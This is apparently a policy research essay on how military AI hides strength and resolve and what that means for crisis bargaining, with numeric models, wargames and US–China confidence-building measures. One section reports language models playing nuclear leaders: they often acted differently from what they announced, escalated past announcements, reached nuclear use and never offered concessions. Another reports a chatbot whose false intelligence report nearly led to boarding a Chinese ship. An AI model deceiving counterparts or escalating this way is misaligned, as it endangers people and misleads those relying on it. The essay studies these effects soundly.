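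General progress in AI may be hard to hide too. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China would notice the United States approaching artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because progress has been fairly steady and even rapid progress would probably take months or years. The exception would be a sudden jump caused by a large breakthrough in algorithms. But a rival could follow the general trend correctly without learning which models are on which drones.

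Chips are easier to count than programs. The Department of Defense estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. It also reported that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain about two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Such figures help estimate the most computing a country could devote to military AI, but not how much it does devote. The use of shell companies also shows that a country can hide large purchases for a time. Photographs of weapons still reveal some limits on what they could do, because better software won't give a small boat a heavier warhead or much more range.

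Combat reveals more about weapons than any display does. According to the annual US intelligence assessment, quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), states have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. Adams describes how the 12-day war of 2025 exposed weaknesses in Iran's forces that Iran tried to repair before the 2026 war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that wars involving smaller powers serve as testing grounds for AI weapons and spread knowledge of what works.

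Governments learn different things from these wars. Adams expects Russia to share lessons from Ukraine with its partners, including China and North Korea. Other countries can see wreckage and videos of attacks, but they don't have the records of how often the weapons failed. Fighting can therefore reduce ignorance overall while giving some governments more private information. The lessons also go out of date quickly. News about the cannon used at the siege of Constantinople was still accurate two years later, but two-year-old news about drone software may not be.

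All this evidence narrows the range of possible strengths, and AI can help analysts process it. The evidence is most useful for judging forces that depend on numbers, range and firepower. AI probably makes strength harder to judge mainly where the outcome depends on software that the two sides keep changing in response to each other, as in drone warfare, jamming and cyberattacks.

### Why a known gap in models doesn't give a known p

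Even if everyone agreed that country B's best AI models were six months behind country A's, neither government could work out its chance of winning a war from that alone. Each would need to know which models the other's forces use, whether they run on the small computers in a drone, whether commanders rely on them, and how much they affect a campaign. The Ottomans broke Constantinople's walls with guns no more advanced than those in western Europe, but they used them better.

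The gap between two countries' public AI models may not match the gap between their military systems. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. A country whose own models lag can benefit from its rival's in this way.

The effect on bargaining can be large. In this example, A has the better AI models and both sides know by how much. Each side is equally likely to have integrated AI into its forces or failed to, and only that side knows which. A's chances of winning are as follows.

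| | B has integrated its AI | B has not |
|---|---|---|
| A has integrated its AI | 55% | 65% |
| A has not | 40% | 50% |

If A has integrated its AI, it expects to win 60 percent of the time on average. If B has integrated its AI, it expects to win 52.5 percent of the time, because it would win 45 percent of wars against an A that has also done so and 60 percent against an A that has not. These expectations add up to 112.5 percent. By Fey and Ramsay's theorem, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if the two sides' costs of war add up to less than 12.5 dollars. If each side could see how far the other had integrated its AI, both would know p and could always find a deal. The gap between the models is common knowledge whether or not they can see this.

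### A crisis game with a hidden algorithm

Most of these arguments are theoretical, but researchers have tested part of the question on people. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, ran the games described in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with Purple, another nuclear power.

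CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same information about the crisis and the military balance, except for an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group learned how capable the AI was, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Purple's moves followed a script, which the players didn't know. In the first round, the players responded to the crisis by choosing three measures from a list of 24. Purple then launched limited strikes on Green's ally, and in the third round it attacked widely, hitting Green's early-warning radars and satellites.

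| What CSIS compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Mix and overall forcefulness of measures, round 1 | No significant difference |
| Which part of Purple's military network to attack | No significant difference |
| Players' ratings of the risk of nuclear escalation | No significant difference |
| Military response to the wide attack, round 3 | Significantly more forceful when Purple's AI was unknown |

The groups also seemed to differ in the first round. On a scale of forcefulness from 1 to 6, players who didn't know about Purple's AI chose level 3 for 60 percent of their measures, compared with 36 percent in the other group. They chose the mildest level 4 times, versus 10 times for the other group. CSIS interprets the middle-level moves as attempts to probe Purple. In the third round, the players who lacked information argued for hitting harder to end the fighting sooner, although they stayed below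 the nuclear threshold.

CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's AI make escalation more likely, but only after fighting has begun. With about 15 players in each group, a study would usually miss all but very large differences, so the lack of significant results in early rounds doesn't show that the information made no difference. CSIS calls for more players, including more from outside the United States, and games with several levels of AI.

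The game also didn't test the bargaining model, because nobody made an offer the other side could accept and Purple would have escalated whatever the players did. Both groups received the same account of the military balance, which probably limited how much Purple's AI could change their estimates of who would win. The second group mainly lacked an understanding of how Purple's leaders used AI to reach decisions. According to CSIS, this group probed to test Purple's resolve as well as its capabilities, and the game's design can't show which they were more unsure about.

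## Does AI also make resolve harder to judge?

The players in the CSIS game who knew little about Purple's AI seemed to probe Purple's resolve as well as its strength. AI could change a government's resolve by replacing soldiers with machines, by making the decision to fight instead of leaders, or by changing the advice leaders hear. None of these changes necessarily makes resolve harder to judge. If both governments know that war would now cost A $5 instead of $20, A is more willing to fight, but B is as certain about A's resolve as before.

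### Fewer soldiers at risk

Using drones and other uncrewed forces puts fewer soldiers at risk, and leaders and voters seem to respond to that. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) cites studies in which American presidents, national security officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. The effect varies, though. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and a co-author ran survey experiments on Americans and called the effects "important but nuanced". RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation written in 2023, found that robotic weapons made no significant difference to Russians' support for a hypothetical intervention, and that moral arguments mattered most.

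A fall in casualties could make resolve easier to judge, because a government that hardly minds casualties and one that minds them a great deal behave more alike when there are fewer of them. In the game where war costs A 5 dollars, A knew only that it would cost B between 0 and 20. Suppose this whole range comes from A's ignorance of how much B's government minds losing soldiers. If machines halve B's losses, the range shrinks to between 0 and 10 dollars, and the chance of war falls from 37.5 percent to 25. But fewer casualties also make war over hidden strength more likely, because the total cost of war falls from 15 dollars to 10. With a spread of 20 dollars in what war is worth to B, the chance of such a war rises from 25 percent to 50.

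This assumes that A knows how many soldiers the machines would replace. If A can't tell whether B's drones could hold a front without infantry, then as far as A knows, B's cost could still be anywhere between 0 and 20 dollars. A would then be unsure about B's resolve because it is unsure what B's drones can do.

### What a lost drone shows

States have often shown resolve by putting their own people in danger. In the earlier example of troops sent to a border, a 20-dollar deployment proved A's resolve because convincing B was worth only 10 dollars to an irresolute A. If drones can make the same show of force for 5 dollars, an irresolute A will send them too, and B learns nothing from the deployment. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, gives this idea some support. They ran an exploratory wargame and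 concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, though they also thought that others might not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment.

Lin-Greenberg tested how people respond when a rival destroys a drone rather than a crewed plane. He put 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed plane whose four crew members died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

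All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while the four that lost a drone instead proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, random assignment would produce this split one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg's survey experiments on military officers also supported the result.

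Some real incidents fit the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Donald Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

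A rival can easily misread such restraint. If Turkey took Russia's silence over the drone as a sign of low resolve, it had reason to expect silence over the jet too. A state's response to losing a machine is therefore poor evidence of what it would do if its people died. Drone incidents may still be less dangerous overall. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says they create "new rungs on the escalation ladder".

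The wargames have limits. The teams planned for a military commander, so they didn't have to answer to voters, and no opposing team reacted to their plans. Lin-Greenberg also expects that a state would respond more forcefully if it kept losing drones, especially if it had few of them.

The political scientist Amy Zegart (2014) challenged the long-standing view that costly signals are the most credible, and suggested that drones might coerce better than troops on the ground. A threat to keep bombing for years is hard to believe if pilots will die, and easier to believe if the state will lose almost nothing. A state that threatens with drones may not show how much it values what is at stake, but it does show that it can keep fighting.

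Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* reports that Zegart drew on a survey of 259 foreign military officers, conducted between 2015 and 2017, and had future uncrewed fighter jets in mind. Her argument covers only cases where the target has no armed drones of its own. An opponent that can strike back brings back the losses and expense of war. Officers' opinions also don't show whether their governments would give in. Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) describes a 2021 article in which Grieco and Hutto reached the opposite conclusion about terrorist groups. They found that armed drones do heavy damage to these groups but make it harder to convey clear threats and promises of restraint.

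### Handing the decision to a machine

A leader can also try to make a threat believable by giving up the choice to back down. Suppose A demands something worth 30 dollars to B and threatens a nuclear strike that would cost B 200. A would suffer terrible retaliation if it carried out the threat, so B may doubt that any leader would do it. If A says a computer will launch the strike whenever B resists, B needs to know whether the computer exists and is switched on, rather than how much A's leaders are willing to suffer.

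B should give in if it puts the chance of this above 15 percent, since 0.15 × 200 = 30. If the threat is a conventional attack that would cost B only 40 dollars, B should give in only if the chance is above 75 percent. A doubtful claim of automation may therefore be enough to make B give in when the weapons are nuclear, but the same claim about conventional forces needs much stronger proof.

That proof is hard to provide. A state without such a system could make the same announcement, and a state that has one would like to keep a secret off switch so it could frighten its rival without the danger. A satellite photograph of a missile doesn't show which program controls it. Automation makes A's resolve matter less if B can verify it, but otherwise gives B something new to misjudge.

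In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that a claim to have activated an automated system can work even if the target only half believes it. They suggest that a state could make the claim more credible by demonstrating the system or by combining public statements with private ones.

The closest real example is the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, which still relied on people. If it detected signs of a nuclear explosion and could not reach the Soviet leadership, it would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. According to *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), three officers would then launch small rockets that would set off the remaining missiles.

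Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument on British citizens and Members of Parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Vladimir Putin threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should join an attack anyway.

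| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation (20% strongly against defying it, compared with 11%) |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024, with milder wording | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
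| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% either way) | 9 percentage points lower with automation |

The MPs thought an automated threat no more likely to lead to nuclear use than a non-automated one, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. In that case, automation made Russia's behaviour harder to judge without changing the MPs' best guess. The MPs may also have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

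All participants also learned from the scenario that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. The results therefore show how people might react once they have proof, but not whether a government could provide it.

Several nuclear powers have said they will keep people in control. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a US law for 2025 calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have authority to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no such pledge. Players in RAND's 2020 wargame tried to signal resolve by changing how much autonomy their conventional weapons had, but in a real crisis the other side might not be able to see that setting. RAND also found that the systems'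 speed led to unintended escalation, which a rival could mistake for resolve.

### Advice from machines

Armed forces already use AI to help make decisions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the American command fighting Iran reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Speeding up targeting is different from advising a president on whether to start a war. Kenneth Payne of King's College London says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving chatbots control of missiles, but that AI is already shaping strategists' discussions.

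Johnson argued in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020) that AI advice would be fundamentally destabilising because it would replace human empathy and critical thinking, but he didn't test this. If he is right, a rival trying to predict a government's choices would need to know which AI system it consulted, what its staff asked and how much its leaders trusted the answers.

People respond differently to a machine's advice. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries on a target-identification task. Participants gave a first answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets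 were less likely than the public to trust the algorithm too much or too little. But the cadets were volunteers identifying targets, and most were years away from being able to advise anyone on a war.

AI systems also differ greatly in the advice they give. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to score its willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100. He wrote five scenarios, varied seven facts in each, such as expected casualties and domestic support, and ran each of the 640 combinations 100 times. The average score was 35. High domestic support raised it by 26 points and a high chance of victory by 23, while heavy military losses, economic damage and other harms each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10.

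He then put the same questions to other models. The average score was 2 for GPT-4o and 39 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. A government that consulted GPT-4o would get very different advice from one that consulted Claude, although a survey score is far from a decision to invade.

Rivals have never been able to hear each other's advisers, and AI advice might even be easier to predict than human advice. A rival that knows which model a government uses can ask that model the same questions, which it can't do with a foreign minister. League and Dawson (2026) similarly suggest in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that knowing an adversary's AI models could help analysts predict its decisions. Governments would then have a reason to hide which models they use.

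### Language models as leaders

Researchers have also let language models play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and each model also played once against itself. The players led two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the game occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent that this was an accident.

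| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements that matched actions | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at the lowest levels of conflict, but at the middle levels it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned to expect this. In one game with a deadline, it held back for most of 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. An accident turned that campaign into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold.

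The opponent misjudged resolve because it treated past restraint as a fixed trait, when that restraint depended on the situation. Threats did little to prevent such outcomes. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice through accidents and once because Gemini chose it. Earlier models also escalated in ways that were hard to predict in a 2024 study, according to a brief from Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University.

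These results are probably a poor guide to human governments, partly because the rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. One side's gain was always the other's loss, whereas in the bargaining theory both sides gain by avoiding war. Payne's players therefore had much less to gain from a deal, which may be why they never offered one. Some prompts also told the attacker that its opportunity might not come again.

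League and Dawson got different results from their own game, in which models could make any move. In two versions, the models set their own goals and found ways to avoid war. When League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't say whether the goals or the freedom to choose moves made the difference.

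Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think the models' training texts are partly responsible. To deter others, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained only on the public statements will overestimate how resolved leaders are. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between language models provide evidence about the models but little about people. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

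The results could still matter if officials use such models to practise. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers played a wargame against ChatGPT, which made Russia's decisions. If a model plays Russia as more resolved than Russia really is, officers who train against it may learn to overestimate Russia's resolve. No one has yet tested whether this happens.

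### Strength and resolve compared

The table sets out the evidence for AI's effects on both kinds of uncertainty.

| Effect of AI | What the evidence shows | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Software hides how strong a force is | Armed forces are adding AI that outsiders can't count or inspect | Governments now judge the odds of victory less accurately |
| Uncrewed forces make states readier to fight | Americans often prefer sending drones, and losing one provokes less retaliation in small wargames and some real incidents | This holds for large wars |
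| Cheap forces weaken signals of resolve | One exploratory wargame suggests that crewed forces may deter better | Rivals misjudge resolve more often as a result |
| Automation commits a state to fight | Surveys find some effect when participants know the system is on | A state could prove this to a rival in a real crisis |
| AI advice makes leaders less predictable | Models differ widely, and some armed forces use AI to choose targets | Advice from AI has changed a decision to go to war |

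It is plausible that AI mainly makes strength harder to judge, but the evidence doesn't establish this. AI gives governments many new secrets about their forces and fewer about their resolve, which was already hard to judge. But researchers have mostly shown that AI weapons and systems exist, and have rarely measured what governments believe about them. Nobody has measured uncertainty about both strength and resolve in the same crisis.

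The two effects may also be connected. The RAND dissertation models two major powers in a dispute over a third country. In this model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefits of fighting. Better drones could do all three at once, so a rival that doesn't know how good they are will be unsure about both strength and resolve.

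In the earlier 100-dollar example, the chance of war was 25 percent when only B's strength was hidden. It rose to 58 percent when B's costs were also hidden and stronger types of B had lower costs. An intelligence service that studied B's drones only to estimate who would win would miss more than half of that 58 percent risk.

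## What does uncertainty about AI-enabled strength mean for crisis stability?

A crisis is stable when neither side gains by attacking or escalating first. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, particularly Schelling's worry that two states with no wish for war might each attack because they fear the other is about to. In bargaining theory, a crisis can also lead to war without this fear, because one side offers less than the other thinks it could win by fighting. AI could make war more likely in both ways.

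### Cheaper wars and wider guesses

In the version of the 100-dollar game where A knows B's costs but not its strength, the chance of war was 1 − C/d. War cost the two sides 15 dollars in total and B's chance of winning lay between 40 and 60 percent, so war followed a quarter of the time. Now suppose that drones do some of the fighting, which cuts the cost of war from 5 dollars to 3 for A and from 10 dollars to 5 for B. Suppose also that A can't tell how good B's software is, so B's chance of winning could be anywhere between 35 and 65 percent.

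| | Total cost of war (C) | Spread (d) | Cost threshold | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $15 | $20 | $10 | 25% |
| Strength is harder to judge | $15 | $30 | $15 | 50% |
| Fighting is cheaper | $8 | $20 | $10 | 60% |
| Both | $8 | $30 | $15 | 73% |

Either change alone at least doubles the risk. Together they also take the total cost of war from above Fey and Ramsay's threshold to below it. Before the changes, any fixed split giving B 50 to 55 dollars would have satisfied A and every type of B. Afterwards the strongest B wants at least 60 dollars and A wants at least 47, so no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

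These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured C or d for a real pair of rivals, and the 73 percent risk applies to a dispute in which one side makes a single offer, while most real crises allow several. The assumption that machines lower the cost of war is also open to doubt. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones on an enormous scale and still lost very large numbers of soldiers. If AI helped each side wreck the other's power grid, C could rise. With a total cost of 20 dollars and the wider spread, the risk would be 33 percent.

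The spread also excludes anything that B doesn't know either, such as how its drones will cope with new jamming.

### Why proof of resolve helps less

Mobilising or making public commitments helps most when the rival is mainly unsure about resolve. Suppose A doesn't know B's cost of war either, and that this cost is unrelated to B's strength. B's cost lies between 0 and 20 dollars in the older version and between 0 and 10 dollars in the version with AI and drones.

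| What B can prove to A | Chance of war, older forces | Chance of war, AI and drones |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 73% |
| Its cost of war | 28% | 73% |
| Its strength | 37.5% | 35% |

With older forces, B would do more for peace by proving its resolve than by proving its strength. With AI and drones, even perfect proof of resolve would not change the risk of war. A more resolute B holds out for more, but a war against it also destroys less, so A has less reason to avoid one. These effects cancel out, and A's best offer is 38 dollars whatever B's cost of war. If B proved its strength, the risk would fall by more than half, but B may lose its advantage by doing so.

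The exact cancellation is specific to this example. In general, evidence about resolve can only remove the uncertainty that comes from resolve, which may be the smaller part of the total.

### Advantages that expire

If attacking first improves a state's chances, the bargaining range shrinks. Suppose each side has a 55 percent chance of winning a 100-dollar prize when it strikes first. With the lower costs, A won't accept less than 55 − 3 = 52 dollars and B won't accept less than 55 − 5 = 50, which adds up to 102. With the older costs of 5 and 10 dollars, their minimums would be 50 and 45, so a deal would be possible. Fearon showed in 1995 that a bargaining range survives only if the total cost of war exceeds the difference between a state's expected winnings when it strikes first and when it is struck first. That difference is 10 dollars here, so a deal is possible when the total cost is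 15 dollars but not when it is 8.

Software adds a second kind of pressure, since an advantage may last only until the next update. Suppose the 100 dollars arrive at 10 a year for ten years, and B has broken into A's networks, which raises B's chance of winning to 65 percent. By next year A will have fixed the weakness and the odds will be even again.

Fighting now is worth 65 − 5 = 60 dollars to B. If B waits, A can hand over at most this year's 10 dollars. Next year 90 dollars will be left, and A could expect 45 − 3 = 42 from a war over them, so it will concede at most 48. B can get at most 10 + 48 = 58 by waiting, so it attacks. B attacks even if both sides know every number, because A can't commit to keep paying for an advantage that B no longer has. At the older costs, B would get only 55 by attacking and up to 60 by waiting, so the two sides would make a deal.

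When the advantage is secret, matters are worse, because A doesn't know that it should be offering this year's money at all.

Several factors reduce the incentive to strike early. A could make a lasting concession, such as a strip of territory that would be hard to retake. B may not be sure that its access still works, and a failed attack would leave it in a war at even odds. If the lead alternates with each update, a state that falls behind this year can expect to catch up, so it has less to lose by waiting. The pressure to strike is strongest on a state that thinks it is ahead now but will not be again.

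### What nuclear weapons change

Two nuclear powers can avoid war despite great uncertainty about each other's conventional forces. In the one-offer game, the gap between what the strongest and weakest types of B expect to win by fighting can't exceed the prize. If the total cost of war is at least as large as the prize, A's best offer is one that every type of B accepts, however little A knows.

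This works even if leaders think nuclear war is unlikely. Suppose nuclear war would do 500 dollars' worth of damage to each side. In the version with AI and drones, conventional fighting costs 8 dollars in total. If both sides think a war has a 1 percent chance of going nuclear, that adds 10 dollars to its expected cost, and the chance of war falls from 73 to 40 percent. If they think a war has a 2 percent chance of going nuclear, the chance of war falls to 7 percent.

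The protection therefore weakens if leaders expect the fighting to stay limited. Under what strategists call the stability–instability paradox, two countries confident that neither would use nuclear weapons may feel freer to fight below that level. Uncrewed forces could encourage such confidence, since states seem to respond less forcefully when they lose machines rather than people.

It also weakens if one side thinks it can destroy the other's retaliatory forces. Suppose AI helps A find B's submarines and mobile missiles, and A believes it could limit the damage from B's retaliation to 50 dollars instead of 500. With a 2 percent chance of escalation, the total cost of war falls from 28 dollars to 19, and the chance of war rises from 7 to 37 percent. B would also have a reason to fire its missiles first, because they might not survive an attack. It might put them on higher alert, which raises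 the risk of an accident. And since B can't inspect A's sensors and software, it could fear that A can find its forces even if A can't.

Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are clearly a lower priority for AI integration at the Department of Defense than other uses. Some nuclear work continues, such as protecting command networks from cyberattack, but so far the department is mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It used AI for analysis and planning in the war with Iran. AI Frontiers cites a study predicting that AI will have little effect on nuclear command and control, which has long used automation without giving machines autonomy.

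Both arguments are mainly about AI inside the nuclear chain of command. A conventional force that used AI to hunt submarines would be outside that chain but would still threaten an opponent's ability to retaliate. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) assesses second-strike credibility and AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons separately from nuclear command. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that Chinese experts also worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and intensify escalation, while China pursues similar capabilities itself.

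### When the facts are wrong

In the bargaining model, a government may not know which type of rival it faces, but its beliefs are right on average. But a government can also be confident and wrong. In the older version of the game, the chance of war is 25 percent. If faulty intelligence convinces A that B's chance of winning is between 20 and 40 percent when it is really between 40 and 60, A offers 25 dollars and every type of B would rather fight. War is then certain, although A is no less confident than before.

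In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American commanders received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that the military planned to intercept the ship, citing four people familiar with the episode. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

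According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot reached its mistaken conclusion by combining public information with classified intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format, so the report looked like any other.

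CNN relied on anonymous sources and couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. The source's remark about a war is also a guess about what China would have done. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* makes the more cautious claim that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. It also reports that CNN's sources knew of similar errors before this one, and that the armed services have no common standard for catching them.

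The Americans were wrong about a cargo, and a perfect estimate of China's strength and resolve would not have prevented that mistake. If they had boarded the ship, China would have had to decide whether the boarding was an error or a deliberate challenge, and might have drawn conclusions about American resolve from an act that didn't reflect it.

Governments made such mistakes long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such ingredients on board. AI may make errors of this kind more frequent or harder to spot, though nobody has counted them. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and relied on them even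 when they knew the answers were wrong. In the 2026 case people did check, but only shortly before the planned operation.

### Hotlines and declared limits

The United States and China have mostly discussed accidents and factual errors. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the two countries' 2024 statement on human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications.

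The two governments went a little further around Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the American account included a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account was vaguer, saying that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and that AI must stay under human control. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The announced measures have no enforcement or verification, and Lonergan says they would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them. She treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and lower the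 risk of accidental escalation.

*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes further proposals from two academics in a long-running unofficial dialogue between the countries. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would ban AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries don't use the same words for different levels of autonomy.

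In Jiang's example, one country's defensive program responds automatically to suspicious activity, the other country mistakes the response for an attack, and each has minutes to decide what to do. A hotline call could establish that nobody had ordered the response. According to Kempkey and colleagues, the Cold War superpowers contained their proxy conflicts partly because they communicated in this way and partly because they had hours to make decisions, time that AI may take away.

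A state that attacked on purpose could also phone its rival and call the attack an accident. A call therefore helps most when the other side can check the claim or when both sides badly want a reason to stop. It does almost nothing to reduce uncertainty about hidden strength.

Crisis communication also depends on the other side answering. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States. The political scientist Carla Freeman, quoted by Baptista and Chen, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

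Declared limits on AI use could keep war highly damaging to both sides, which a hotline can't do. If neither side used AI against the other's nuclear command systems, each could be more confident that its ability to retaliate would survive an attack. But neither can see whether the other is keeping the promise.

### Announcing tests

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Giving similar notice of AI tests, such as drone exercises or large cyber drills, could serve the same purpose.

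A rival that could see a state run a test would know the state had learned something about its own strength, even if the results stayed secret. In Gibilisco and colleagues' model, when a test costs B $1.60 and A can't tell whether B has tested, war follows 35 percent of the time. If A could see whether B had tested, it would offer 45 after a test and 40 otherwise. B would then always test, and the chance of war would fall to 25 percent.

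That is an improvement only when tests are fairly cheap. If a test costs between $2.50 and about $5.60, B wouldn't test in secret, and there would be no war. With notice, B would test just to get the better offer, and the risk of war would rise to 25 percent.

A would need to see the test, not just hear about it, because B would gain by claiming to have tested even if it hadn't. This limits the value of giving A notice of tests run as simulations.

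### Inspection and its price

Inspection deals with hidden strength directly. In the version with AI and drones, an inspection that cut the spread from 30 dollars to 15 would lower the chance of war from 73 to 47 percent, and one that cut the spread to 8 dollars would remove the risk.

Inspectors may learn how to defeat the forces they inspect. Suppose B has the strongest army possible, with a 65 percent chance of winning, so war is worth 60 dollars to it. If B proves its strength, A will concede up to 68, and they settle halfway at 64. But if the inspection also shows A how to disguise its ships from B's software and takes 5 points off B's chance of winning, they settle at 59, and B would have done better to fight. Inspection is worthwhile for B only if it lowers B's chance of winning by at most 4 points, which is half the total cost of war. At the older, higher cost, the limit was 7.5.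 So a lower cost of fighting makes war more likely and also makes strong states less willing to accept the inspections that would prevent it.

If A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer instead of meeting B halfway, inspection is even harder to arrange, because A would offer an inspected B exactly 60 dollars and B would gain nothing by allowing the inspection.

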